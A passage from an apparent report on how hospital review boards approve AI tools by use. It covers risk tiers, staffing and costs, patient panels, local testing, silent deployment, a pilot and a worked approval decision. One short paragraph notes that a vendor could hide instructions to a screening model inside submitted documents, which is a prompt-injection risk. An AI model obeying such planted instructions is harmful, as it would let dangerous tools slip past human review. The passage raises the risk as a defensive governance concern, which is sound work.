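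The FDA's discussion paper ranks software similarly, from giving information, to directing action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category, because the AI Act's definitions already cover them. However, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems are harder to discern.

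The hospital assistant can only read records, so its draft approval avoids most of this. If the digital department later wants it to place referrals in a queue, the board will treat that as a new use, even if the model and the screen look the same.

### Can approval by use work at all?

There is a serious argument that a board cannot approve each use separately. If a medical group has 5,000 clinicians and one in fifty thinks of a useful new task each month, the board will face a hundred new uses a month. If it can decide only ten, it will never catch up. Uses are also hard to separate, because a conversation can move from summary to diagnosis in one sentence, and neither the user nor the model can be relied on to stop at the boundary.

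Restrictions can also do harm. In the trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone did far better than unaided doctors. If an assistant is better at diagnosis than the person using it, a rule against asking it for a diagnosis could hurt patients. Staff may also turn to private accounts, for which the hospital has no logs. Doctors have never needed a committee's permission to open a textbook or ask a colleague, and it is fair to ask why they should need it to use this tool.

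Most of those hundred tasks would be new ways of finding or restating what is in the chart, which the rule on unlisted tasks already allows. The board has to examine only the ones that recommend a decision or take an action. If those are still too many, it can group similar requests and review them together.

The board can influence what the hospital comes to depend on, even though it cannot stop a doctor from typing a question. Checking a diagnosis against the assistant once a week carries a small risk and is probably beneficial. Running an emergency department at night without a senior doctor because the assistant is available carries a much larger risk, which people will see only if they look beyond single conversations. Textbooks do not create this risk, because no hospital uses them in place of night cover.

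GPT-4's result in that trial is a good reason to test diagnosis as a use and approve it if the results hold up. A review is still needed, because doctors with access to the model did hardly better than those without it. Any benefit from the model depended on how people used it, which is what a review of the use examines.

The critics are right that a board can draw its categories too narrowly. If a quarter of the sampled questions are still outside the approval after a year, despite training and reminders, the list of approved uses no longer matches how the hospital works. The board should then test the assistant on what staff are using it for, and either approve those uses or disconnect the assistant from the records.

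## Sorting requests by risk and staffing the reviews

A board that examines every request in full will soon fall years behind. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the data science team at Stanford Health Care had enough staff to finish one AI assessment a month. At that pace, 200 requests would take almost 17 years. The usual remedy is to sort requests into risk tiers, give all requests in a tier the same depth of review, and keep full reviews for the highest tier.

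### From one entry point to a risk tier

Sorting requests by risk works only if they all go to the same place. Duke Health in North Carolina requires staff to register all electronic algorithms that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers simple formulas that clinicians have agreed on among themselves. UChicago Medicine sorts every submission by risk before anyone evaluates it, as Dyrda (2026) reports in *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*. A register also helps with enforcement, because the finance office and the technicians can turn away any project without a register number.

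The applicant then fills in a short form. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, want research applicants to state what the system does, for whom and in what setting, and which decisions people may not base on its output. The four-hospital group in the first invented case adds questions about harm, and its form still fits on two pages:

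- What will the user do next because of the output?
- If the output is wrong, what is the worst likely harm to a patient, and how soon would it happen?
- Could the user spot the error from what is on the screen?
- Can the tool send messages, place orders or change records?
- Will patients see any output that no member of staff has read?
- How many patients will it affect each month?
- Which data and which registered tools does it connect to?

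The board's coordinator, rather than the applicant, assigns the risk tier based on the most serious of the applicant's answers. If the coordinator added up points instead, a tool that suggests insulin doses could end up in a middle tier because it has few users and needs little data.

Parkview Health in Indiana sorts AI tools by their effect on care. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous validation, while scheduling assistants get a lighter review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. At Valley Health System in New Jersey, vendors answer a detailed questionnaire and a task force writes a risk assessment, but the assessment is advisory, and clinicians decide which products to use.

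Duke sorts one kind of request by number of users. Users of Scout, its assistant for searching patient records, can save an instruction as a reusable task, and *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* sets out the rules for doing so. A person who saves a task for private use needs no further approval but must check every output. Before a task is shared with up to about five people, the local team must test it on at least five patient cases and get more than 85 percent success on accuracy, completeness and relevance. Sharing with up to about 20 people requires a central review and at least 30 test runs, which must also cover safety. Wider use requires the health system's approval and continuing automated audits.

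By August 2026, users had saved 752 tasks, two of which had completed system-wide approval. The scheme saves Duke's central reviewers a lot of work, but it leaves users to check most tasks themselves. Nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

The four-hospital group sets each request's tier by its effect on care, and uses the number of patients to decide how many test cases the applicant must supply. The number of users is a poor measure of risk by itself. One doctor privately using AI to add up opioid doses could kill a patient, while a thousand people could use it to search hospital policies with little danger. The group expects 200 requests a year.

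| Tier | Examples | Who may approve | Requests a year | Staff hours per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafting meeting notes; searching hospital policies | The coordinator, using a checklist | 110 | 2 |
| Medium | A new summary task for an assistant that the board has already approved | Two trained reviewers, at least one of whom does the work in question | 60 | 15 |
| High | Any high-impact use; any new tool with access to patient records; any tool that acts without a person's approval | The full board, by vote | 30 | 120 |

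As in expedited review of research, the coordinator and the two reviewers can approve a request or send it up a tier, but only the full board can refuse it. The records assistant goes to the full board because it is a new tool with access to patient records.

A tool's tier can change after approval. UChicago Medicine re-evaluates its in-house chatbot for each new use case and each update of the underlying model, as Kao, Himelhoch and Oommen (2025) explain in *Evaluating UCM Internal Chatbot ChatUCM*. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a proposed protocol for AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, requires a committee to look at a tool in the lightest tier if any one of its risk scores rises by a point.

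### Understated risks and split projects

In the four-hospital group, a lower tier saves the applicant weeks of waiting, so applicants have a reason to play down risk, much as US agencies had a reason to drop the high-impact label. Many play it down without meaning to. Eto and colleagues observe that clinicians who build their own AI tools often have little training in testing software, and that people frequently underestimate the bias and later harm these tools can cause. They also criticise a set of AI questions for research boards at the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it relied on investigators' own assurances and gave reviewers no criteria for judging the answers. Even when an applicant sincerely writes that a nurse will check every summary, the coordinator should ask how many summaries each nurse will get per shift and how long a check takes.

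Splitting a project into smaller requests is harder to notice. After the group's board excludes ranking patients by urgency from its draft approval, the digital department submits two small requests. One would have the records assistant mark new abnormal test results on the handoff list, and the other would let nurses sort that list by number of marks. Each looks like a medium-tier change, but together they rank patients by urgency, and do it badly, because a patient with one alarming result would come below a patient with four trivial ones. Two teams wrote the requests, and neither meant to deceive anyone. The coordinator notices the overlap because both forms mention the same list, and sends them to the full board as one project.

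Each year the board also rechecks a random tenth of the 170 low-tier and medium-tier requests, or 17 files. A reviewer who had no part in the first decision spends about ten hours on each file, talks to users and decides the tier again. If eight of the 170 requests belong in a higher tier, the sample has about a 58 percent chance of including at least one of them and will miss about seven on average. Random checks are therefore better for estimating how often requests are sorted wrongly than for finding each mistake.

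Targeted checks catch more. The coordinator can compare the form with the vendor's marketing, since the vendor may advertise faster diagnosis where the applicant wrote "summaries". The coordinator can also find many split projects by searching the register for requests that share a vendor, a data connection or a group of patients. When a check finds a use in the wrong tier, the department has to stop it until the proper review is complete, so that understating the risk on the form doesn't let a department start early.

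### How many reviews a team can carry

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the number of reviews that will be open at once:

average number open = requests arriving per year × average years per review

Stanford's team used Little's law to plan its work. It estimated that finishing one assessment a month required having two open at any time, which means that each takes about two months. An assessment can cover just one stage of a project, and the team aimed to see three to five projects a year through to deployment.

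If a full review takes two months, fully reviewing all 200 requests in the four-hospital group would mean 200 × 1/6, or about 33, reviews open at once. If only the 30 high-tier requests (15 percent) get a full review, 30 × 1/6, or 5, would be open at once. The 60 medium-tier requests, at two weeks each, add two or three shorter reviews at any time.

The difference in cost is just as large. The group assumes that an hour of staff time costs $100 and that a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year. Fully reviewing every request would take 24,000 hours, or 15 full-time staff and $2.4 million. With tiers, the three kinds of review take 4,720 hours and the spot checks another 170, or about three full-time staff and $490,000 in total. These figures are invented, and a hospital should replace them with its own after timing its first few reviews.

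A full review at these rates costs $12,000. This seems reasonable next to the cost of deployment, since Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single AI model into a hospital's workflow.

Little's law applies to long-run averages and assumes that the team keeps up. If 40 high-tier requests arrive in a year and the team can finish 30, ten are left over, and the next applicant waits an extra four months. The board will then feel pressure to move uses into a lower tier just to shorten the queue. If missing documents stretch the average review from two months to three, seven or eight reviews will be open at a time instead of five, so the coordinator should return incomplete files before a review begins.

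Reviewers can also skip parts of a review that a tool does not need. When Stanford's team assessed the use of GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, it skipped the financial projections and usefulness estimate and examined only the ethical questions before a pilot.

### Who should sit on the board

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews published frameworks for hospital AI. The frameworks generally recommend a committee of clinicians, data scientists, AI developers, experts in ethics and law, and patients. Some propose specialist subpanels under an executive committee.

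Practicing clinicians sit on the review board to notice errors that look right to everyone else. In April 2026, clinicians at Duke tested a Scout task that wrote discharge summaries and found that the model sometimes misread written dose instructions and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write such notes could see the mistake. Duke changed the task to copy medication details word for word, and later made this a rule for all of Scout. Judges and benefits officers have the same role on the joint board for the legal drafting assistant.

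A statistician can tell whether a test proves anything. For example, Duke requires at least five test cases before a task is shared with a few colleagues. If each case counts as a pass or a fail, a task that fails one case in five on average still has a 33 percent chance of passing all five. Over 30 runs, the same task would almost certainly fail at least once.

Security and privacy staff look for faults that doctors would not think to test for. Duke's security office spent the first months of 2026 testing Scout. It could not extract one patient's data through another's chart, but it found that the stand-alone version relied entirely on the patient-record system to decide who could see which patient. Duke fixed this before the wider launch. An ethicist asks who gains and who pays, for example when a tool that improves billing codes would also raise patients' bills.

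Members from outside the hospital don't report to anyone who works there and have no savings target. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy who co-directs Stanford's ethics lab for health AI, told STAT News that clinicians and informatics leaders easily "fall in love with technological solutions". Stanford FSI includes her remark in *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*.

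The four-hospital group appoints nine voting members: two doctors, a nurse, a pharmacist, a statistician, a security and privacy officer, an ethicist, and two people from outside, one of them a patient. They serve three-year terms, and three of the terms end each year so that the board never loses most of its experience at once. A meeting needs five members, including a clinician who does the work in question, an outside member, and the statistician or a deputy. Without the statistician or a deputy, the board could approve a tool based on a test that nobody at the meeting was trained to assess.

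Thirty full reviews a year take each member most of a working day every month. The hospitals therefore release staff members from other duties for that time and pay outside members by the hour. Nobody's pay depends on how many uses the board approves. New members first learn the basics of how language models fail. They then review several old files without seeing the outcome and compare their decisions with the board's. This teaches them more than a lecture would and shows the chair where experienced members disagree.

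Members declare their interests once a year and again for each file. A member has a conflict if they own shares in the vendor, receive research money from it, earn a bonus that depends on the savings from the tool, helped build the tool, or work for the person who requested it. A conflicted member may answer questions but then leaves the room, does not vote and does not count towards the quorum. If no remaining member has the right expertise, the board hires an outside reviewer.

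Tools that hospitals build for themselves make this harder, because the people who understand them best are often their developers. At Duke, the institute that developed Scout also receives the test results for tasks shared with up to 20 people, although other offices approved Scout itself. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI failures in hospitals, recommends that the reviewing authority be independent of AI development and vendor relationships. The same rule makes sense for reviews before deployment. The joint board for the courts faces a different conflict of interest. A lawyer who represents claimants would be a valuable member but could gain an advantage in current cases from knowing how the assistant drafts refusals, so the board looks for one who practises in another region.

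### What patients added at Stanford

*Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) notes that patients rarely take part in AI governance in US hospitals. Stanford began to include them in autumn 2024. It recruited 14 patients, although the web page for HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* gives the number as 10. The patients came from an existing volunteer programme and differ in age, race, health and profession. Some had long careers in computer science and others were new to AI. Stanford trains them in the fundamentals and pays them for their time.

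For each proposed tool, the ethics team writes a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, how well it works and how it might affect patients and staff. Four panel members then discuss it on a video call with a moderator. The ethicists draft a report based on this discussion and on interviews with clinicians and developers, and the whole panel can suggest changes. The report goes to the health system's leaders as a recommendation, and the patients have no vote on deployment.

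The lab's directors, Mello and the anaesthetist Danton Char, wrote with two of the patients that after a year the panel was giving useful advice without slowing assessments down. They added that people who have had a lot of care at the hospital can point out problems in the workflows where it is introducing AI. STAT News credited the panel with reshaping decisions on matters such as alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. The favourable account by Mello and colleagues comes from people who run the panel or sit on it, and nobody has compared assessments with and without patients. But their claim about workflows is believable, because a patient who has spent weeks on a ward has seen things that the ward's managers have not.

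A panel like this can still leave out the people with most at stake. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* warns that researchers and technologists tend to hold the power unless the patients have considerable privilege. People who are very ill may not manage a regular video call, so a board could also pay for short bedside interviews. Claimants may not feel free to criticise the benefits agency while it is deciding their claim, so it recruits former claimants through advice charities instead.

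### What boards have to work with

Few hospitals seem to spend much on reviewing AI. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025. Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* reports that the median hospital planned to spend 4.2 percent of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety. The median was 6.8 percent in large systems and 2.3 percent in small hospitals. Only 29 percent of respondents had policies in force on matters such as listing and approving models, and 22 percent said they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days. A third said one of the main barriers to an audit was confusion over whether IT, quality or compliance staff were responsible. These figures do not include the number of people who review AI or the hours they have for it.

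For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and 10 administrators from 10 research ethics committees in Tanzania. Two-thirds of the members had more than five years' experience, but only one was an IT specialist. The committees depended on outside experts to review AI studies, and files piled up when those experts were unavailable. Money was short and came partly from applicants' fees. One administrator said the office could check that forms were complete but not whether an algorithm was fair. These committees review research and have fewer resources than most US hospitals, but the administrator's remark probably applies to many hospital boards too.

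### AI as a reviewer's assistant

Language models could relieve some of this shortage. Eto and colleagues cite proposals to have models screen applications before a research board reads them. A model can check that a file is complete, compare the form with 200 pages of vendor documents, and search the register for overlapping projects. It would probably have found the two halves of the ranking feature within minutes. If screening saved a fifth of the time spent on full reviews, the four-hospital group would gain 720 hours a year.

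Relying on a model to sort requests carries risks. The model may miss faults that it shares with a tool built on a similar model. Applicants will learn which phrases lead to a low risk tier, and a vendor could hide instructions to the model in the documents it submits. Reviewers may also stop reading files that the model has passed. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the law that controls US government agencies and suggests delegating to AI only for limited purposes, requiring it to give reasons, and possibly leaving the final decision to an accountable person.

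The group's board lets a model recommend a higher tier but never a lower one, so a mistake by the model can waste reviewers' time but cannot let a dangerous tool avoid the full board. Before relying on the model, the coordinator runs it on the previous year's files and counts the wrongly tiered requests it misses.

### Sharing a board

Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks often assume resources that smaller organisations lack. A hospital with 20 requests a year cannot justify employing a statistician and a security specialist for the three that need full review. Ten such hospitals sharing a board would have the same load as the four-hospital group, and each would pay about $49,000. The cost could be lower, because many of their requests would concern the same products. There is a precedent in medical research, where hospitals often accept another institution's review of a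 shared study.

A shared board can examine the model and the product once for everyone, but it cannot tell whether nurses in a particular hospital have time to check the output. Each hospital therefore still needs a few people to test the tool in its own workflow, and each should keep the right to refuse it. Small hospitals can also reuse others' work. HEAL-AI's *Resources* include sample ethics reports on an ambient scribe, a radiology tool and a tool for insurance denials, all of which anyone may download and use. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, suggests that hospitals work with specialty societies that know particular tools better than they do.

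Courts could share reviews in the same way, and small courts probably have even fewer technical staff than small hospitals. Neighbouring regions might jointly test whether a drafting assistant invents precedents or leaves out a party's argument. But the law differs between regions, so a draft order that is correct in one may cite the wrong deadline for appeal in another. Each region would need its own judges to check the shared result against local law before accepting it.

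## Reviewing a medical use: the file, the tests and the decision

A full review has to establish whether a tool works in a particular hospital and whether using it would help anyone. A model that predicts sepsis accurately may help nobody if the ward has no nurse free to respond to its alerts. Stanford Health Care and Duke Health have both built reviews that examine the model together with the workflow around it.

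### Stanford's three stages

Stanford requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment. Callahan and colleagues call this assessment FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". The first stage covers whether the tool is worth having, the second how to install it, and the third how to measure its effects.

The assessors begin by writing down the problem and looking for alternatives to the proposed model. They draw a diagram of the workflow that marks each point where the model's output would lead someone to act. Then they estimate the tool's usefulness with a simulation program called APLUS, which combines the model's performance with the number of staff available to act on its output and the value of each possible outcome. Suppose a model correctly identifies 20 patients a day who need a phone call, but the clinic has time for only five calls. Three-quarters of the correct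 predictions will help nobody, and making the model more accurate would help little.

The measure of value depends on the use. For a tool meant to prevent readmissions, it might be the number of days patients spend in hospital over the next six months. For one that screens emergency patients for heart attacks, it would be how long they wait to be seen. Financial analysts separately compare the cost of buying, running and staffing the tool with the cost of the current arrangement.

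HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes how a Stanford lab writes the ethics report. A small team has 30 days to interview eight to ten people, drawn from those proposing the tool, those who would use it, and patients. The team looks for differences in what these groups expect. For example, developers may prefer few false alarms, while patients would accept more of them to avoid a missed diagnosis. Ten interviews can reveal such a disagreement, but they can't show how common it is. Members of the patient panel and a group of AI ethics experts then check the draft.

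HEAL-AI also coaches applicants to make the strongest case for their proposals. This probably improves the proposals, but people who have spent a month improving a plan may find it hard to recommend rejecting it. Stanford reduces the problem by giving the decision to a separate Data Science Executive Committee of leaders from the health system and the medical school.

In the second stage, the assessors plan how to test the model on Stanford's own data and connect it to the hospital's systems. They also name one person responsible for the clinical service, one for the budget and one for the software. Some proposals may stop at this stage because the hospital lacks the infrastructure. The third stage produces a plan for trying the tool out, monitoring it, and updating or retiring it.

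### What happened to the proposals

Two of Stanford's first six proposals advanced to implementation.

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Financial projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed arteries in the limbs | About 1,400 | Sustainable | Advanced |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Sustainable | Advanced |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustainable | Did not advance; no published reason |
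| Detecting heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside funding | Too few patients for the cost |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside funding | Full-time outreach nurses cost too much for so few patients |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside funding | Cost of missed cases too high compared with the benefit of those found |

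The published reasons mostly concern money and scale. The assessors raised ethical concerns about all six proposals, including the two that advanced. One aim of the artery screening was to miss fewer cases among women and non-white patients, but most of the people it would reach were white. The documentation tool could raise patients' bills. According to Callahan and colleagues, the committee tended to favour projects that would benefit many patients and cover their own costs, as long as the hospital could monitor the ethical problems or fix them by changing the workflow.

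A hospital with a limited budget has to consider how many patients a use would reach, but a board should also ask for the expected benefit per patient. Faster treatment for 150 people having heart attacks may be worth more than tidier records for 35,000.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment" across nine applications at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Neither retirement was a failure. One retired tool predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor, and it became unnecessary when the hospital raised its daily staffing. The model that was not deployed had performed poorly before anyone used it in patient care, so this is the only one of the 13 events in which the review clearly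 stopped a bad tool.

Counts from other health systems are hard to compare with these. CommonSpirit's count of 17 refusals doesn't include the total number of proposals. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that Duke had 52 algorithms under oversight in 2022 but doesn't give the number of refusals. Even a complete count would leave out the teams that dropped a weak idea after the first meeting.

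### Duke's checkpoints

Duke Health evaluates the algorithms on its register at checkpoints, from development or purchase through to monitoring. A main committee and three specialist subcommittees share the work. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, divide the process into four phases:

- **Model development:** The team tests the model on past data.
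- **Silent evaluation:** The model runs on live data, but clinicians do not see its alerts.
- **Effectiveness evaluation:** A small group of users works with the model, and the team compares the results with the existing standard.
- **General deployment:** The model enters ordinary care, and staff check regularly whether its performance has changed.

Each phase puts more people at risk from a bad model, so more evidence is needed before the number of users increases. Stanford's first stage comes even earlier, so an idea can be rejected before anyone has built the model.

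Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist for a faster review, gives a good idea of what the file should contain. It has applicants assess the consequences of false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). They can support this assessment with a chart review on a small, representative group of patients. They can also submit training materials, screenshots of the interface and criteria for retiring the tool. Screenshots let a reviewer see whether a nurse can reach the source of a claim in one click or has to search for it. Setting retirement criteria before launch is sensible because no department depends on the tool yet.

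### From outside evidence to the hospital's own records

The four-hospital group's board combines the two approaches in its review of the records assistant. It starts with nursing handoff. The digital department says in its application that nurses spend 25 minutes preparing for each shift change, and the board sends two reviewers to watch. They find that nurses lose much of this time because overnight events at two of the hospitals are spread across several screens. A shared one-page template would fix part of the problem without AI. The board asks the department to introduce the template first, so that the assistant does not later get credit for time the template saves.

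Next the board looks for evidence from elsewhere, much of which comes from artificial conditions. The review *Large language models in healthcare* covers 78 studies, of which 69 used benchmarks or simulations and only nine reported use in real clinical care. Evidence on bias has a similar weakness. Most of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed reported that their methods reduced bias, but all of them used past data rather than testing the methods in a working clinic. These studies also predate ChatGPT. The board can use them to decide which faults to look for, but not to determine whether the assistant has them.

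The assistant therefore needs a test on local records. UW Health requires one for every model, including those from vendors, and has clinicians review the results. In a 2023 national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs*, only 61 percent of US hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and only 44 percent had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and their predictive models are much easier to test than a chat assistant.

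A summary, unlike a readmission score, can be wrong in many ways, and people have to judge how much each error matters. The group assigns two clinicians to each test case. Before seeing the assistant's answer, they separately read the chart and list the facts a good answer must include. They then check the answer and mark each invented, incorrect or missing fact as harmless or serious. A third clinician settles disagreements.

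The clinicians make their lists first because omissions are hard to see. A fluent summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy looks complete to anyone who has not read the chart. In tests by Duke's researchers, language tools occasionally left out critical information, as Axios' *Duke researchers examine AI safety in a health care setting* (2025) reports. AI-drafted replies to patients were good in tone but had gaps in completeness, according to Raths, in *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models*. The group scores completeness separately because good writing could make up for a missing fact in a single quality score.

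A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. The testers run 50 of the questions five times each and reword some of them as a tired nurse might. If one run in five leaves out the allergy, the board counts that as a serious fault even if the other four are correct, because a nurse on the ward will see only one answer.

### Value judgments in medical advice

Some medical questions have no single correct answer. A doctor who recommends palliative care over aggressive treatment weighs comfort against a chance of longer life, and another good doctor might advise the opposite. A model that answers such questions also has to favour one value over another, and an accuracy test will not show which one.

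Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these preferences in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and had physicians check them. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient go. The researchers put each dilemma to 12 models, ten times per model, and 25 physicians answered each dilemma once.

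In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option won more than 70 percent of the physicians' votes. In 82 percent of the dilemmas, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most, although they often acknowledged the values on both sides.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. They subtracted the second option's labels from the first's and fitted this equation:

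log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁ × difference in autonomy + w₂ × difference in benefit + w₃ × difference in harm avoidance + w₄ × difference in justice

A larger weight *w* means that the value had more influence on the choices. Most of the models had weights within the range found among the physicians. The weights are less certain than the choices, because physicians who labelled the options again agreed with each other only 59 percent of the time. The test also forced a choice, whereas an assistant on a ward could set out both options. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

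The finding about consistency matters more to a board than any model's exact weights. Patients who see different doctors get a mixture of reasonable advice, and a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another. If every doctor in four hospitals consults the same model, its preference could push all their advice in the same direction. A board that approves an assistant for treatment advice should test it on dilemmas like these and require it to present both options where physicians are divided.

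The records assistant is not allowed to recommend treatment, but it still determines which facts come first. The board's ethicist interviews nine people about this ordering and analyses the transcripts using a template from HEAL-AI. Doctors want the latest test results at the top. A patient who has spent months in hospital asks why her wish not to go back on a ventilator appeared on the second page of her notes. Several nurses agree with her, and the department changes the handoff format so that patients' recorded treatment wishes come first. Another patient worries that every summary will mention a psychiatric diagnosis from 20 years ago. The board decides that the assistant should include old diagnoses only if they are relevant to current care, and adds this to the graders' instructions.

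### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the assistant makes no serious errors in 300 cases. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a useful approximation, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an error

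If the board tests 300 cases and finds no serious errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the serious error rate is below about 1 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If staff ask 40,000 questions a month, a 1 percent rate means 400 serious errors a month, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 40.

Grading is expensive, however. If two clinicians spend 20 minutes each on a case, 300 cases take 200 hours and cost $20,000 at the group's rate of $100 an hour. Three thousand cases would cost $200,000 for each of the assistant's three intended tasks. The applicant pays for this testing, which is separate from the board's own 120 hours of work. The board settles for 300 cases per task before silent deployment and has the graders continue counting after that.

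The calculation is easy to misuse. Ten questions about each of 30 patients don't count as 300 independent cases, because one badly organised chart can cause errors in all ten answers. Repeating the same question doesn't add cases. And if only 30 of 300 patients need an interpreter, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above about 10 percent. The department therefore includes extra patients from groups the board is worried about and reports their results separately.

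The board also needs to know how often staff make the same errors. The graders assess work by nurses, doctors and pharmacists on the same patients, in the same format, without knowing who or what produced it. They find these numbers of cases with a serious error:

| Task, 300 patients each | Assistant | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a chart before a visit | 0 | 2 |
| Preparing a nursing handoff | 3 | 9 |
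| Comparing medicine lists | 12 | 3 |

If the board had required fewer than one serious error per 1,000 handoffs, it would have rejected an assistant that made a third as many serious errors as the nurses. That difference could still be due to chance. On medicine lists, the assistant did worse than the pharmacists who do the job now, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The assistant and the nurses could make errors at the same rate and still pose different risks. Nurses make different mistakes from one another, and colleagues learn whose handoffs to double-check, but the assistant might leave out the same kind of fact on every ward in all four hospitals. The graders therefore check its 12 medicine errors for a pattern and find that nine involve drugs given by injection every few weeks, which the hospitals record in a separate part of the chart. The vendor can probably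 fix this fault.

### Silent deployment and limited live use

Old charts are easier to summarise than live ones because they are complete. A live chart may still lack test results or a doctor's signature on the night's note. Silent deployment tests a system under these conditions without letting it influence care. Callahan and colleagues use it to check that a model receives the intended data, that its output matches the earlier tests, and that neither the data nor the output changes over time. Hospitals can do this within ordinary record software. *DEPLOYR* describes a system that ran several models silently in Stanford's live patient records, each triggered by the click of a button.

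A chat assistant is harder to run silently because it does nothing until someone asks it a question. The group has the assistant write a hidden handoff note for every patient on six wards at each shift change. For other tasks, volunteers write down what they would have asked, and the department puts those questions to the assistant within the hour. A grader who sees from the chart that a patient is in danger must phone the ward, even though this spoils the case as a test.

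After four weeks, the graders notice that morning handoffs at one hospital often lack the latest blood results. The assistant's copy of that hospital's records updates only once an hour, so it misses results that arrive shortly before seven. Testing on old charts could not have revealed this problem. The department speeds up the connection and adds the time of the last update to every summary.

Silent deployment cannot show what people will do with the output, so the next step is live use by a small group. This step needs a comparison and a measure of harm as well as convenience. Duke Cancer Institute recently completed a pilot of this kind with an AI agent that answers calls to its nurse triage line. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot, and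 that the institute is now extending the agent to all eight of its sites. The drop is good evidence of reduced workload. To judge safety, a board would also want to know how many of the callers who did not go straight to a nurse had needed one urgently, and how long they waited.

Utah is running a trial of AI prescription renewals with the company Doctronic. Under the terms announced in January 2026, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could renew drugs in that class by itself. Going class by class is a good idea, because success with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a serious error would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a serious-error rate above about 1.2 percent in that class.

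But agreement with physicians is a weak test, because most renewal requests are routine. If physicians would grant 95 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95 percent of the time and miss every patient who should have stopped the drug. A gate like Utah's should also require a minimum number of cases in which the right answer is to refuse or to call the patient in. Boards can add such cases from old records if too few turn up during the trial.

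The four-hospital group gives nurses on four wards access to the assistant for eight weeks and compares those wards with four similar ones that have only the new template. The department wants to publish the results, so it gets the IRB's approval first. Duke Health warns applicants that its committee may require an IRB-approved protocol before clinical use. For the first two weeks, nurses check every AI handoff against the chart before passing it on. After that, they check what they think necessary, and graders count the serious errors that reach the next shift.

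Nurses with the assistant spend 14 minutes preparing each handoff, compared with 19 on the other wards. Serious errors reach the next shift in 5 of 400 graded handoffs with the assistant and 8 of 400 without it. The time saving is clear, but the difference in errors is too small to show that the assistant makes care safer. A large increase in errors is unlikely.

### The decision on the records assistant

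The board approves the assistant for 12 months for chart summaries and nursing handoffs, but rejects it for comparing medicine lists. Seven members vote in favour and two against. The dissenters argue that eight weeks is too short to tell whether nurses will gradually stop reading charts, and the board publishes their reasons with its decision. The board also requires that, after six months, the department repeat the comparison with wards that lack the assistant, so some wards have to wait longer for it.

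The other conditions follow from the tests. Every summary must show when its data was last updated, and a patient's recorded wishes must stay at the top of the handoff. The department must keep its own record of which model version is running, as Ngwu recommends, and return to the board if the vendor changes the model or a hospital reorganises its shifts. The named senior doctor must switch the assistant off for that task if serious errors in the monthly sample exceed 3 percent, which was the rate in the nurses' own handoffs before the department began using the assistant.

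The department can apply again to use the assistant for medicine lists once the vendor has fixed the problem with injected drugs. It must repeat the test with 300 new patients, because the vendor has seen the cases that the assistant got wrong and could correct those without fixing the underlying fault.

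## Reviewing a use in courts, public agencies and law practice

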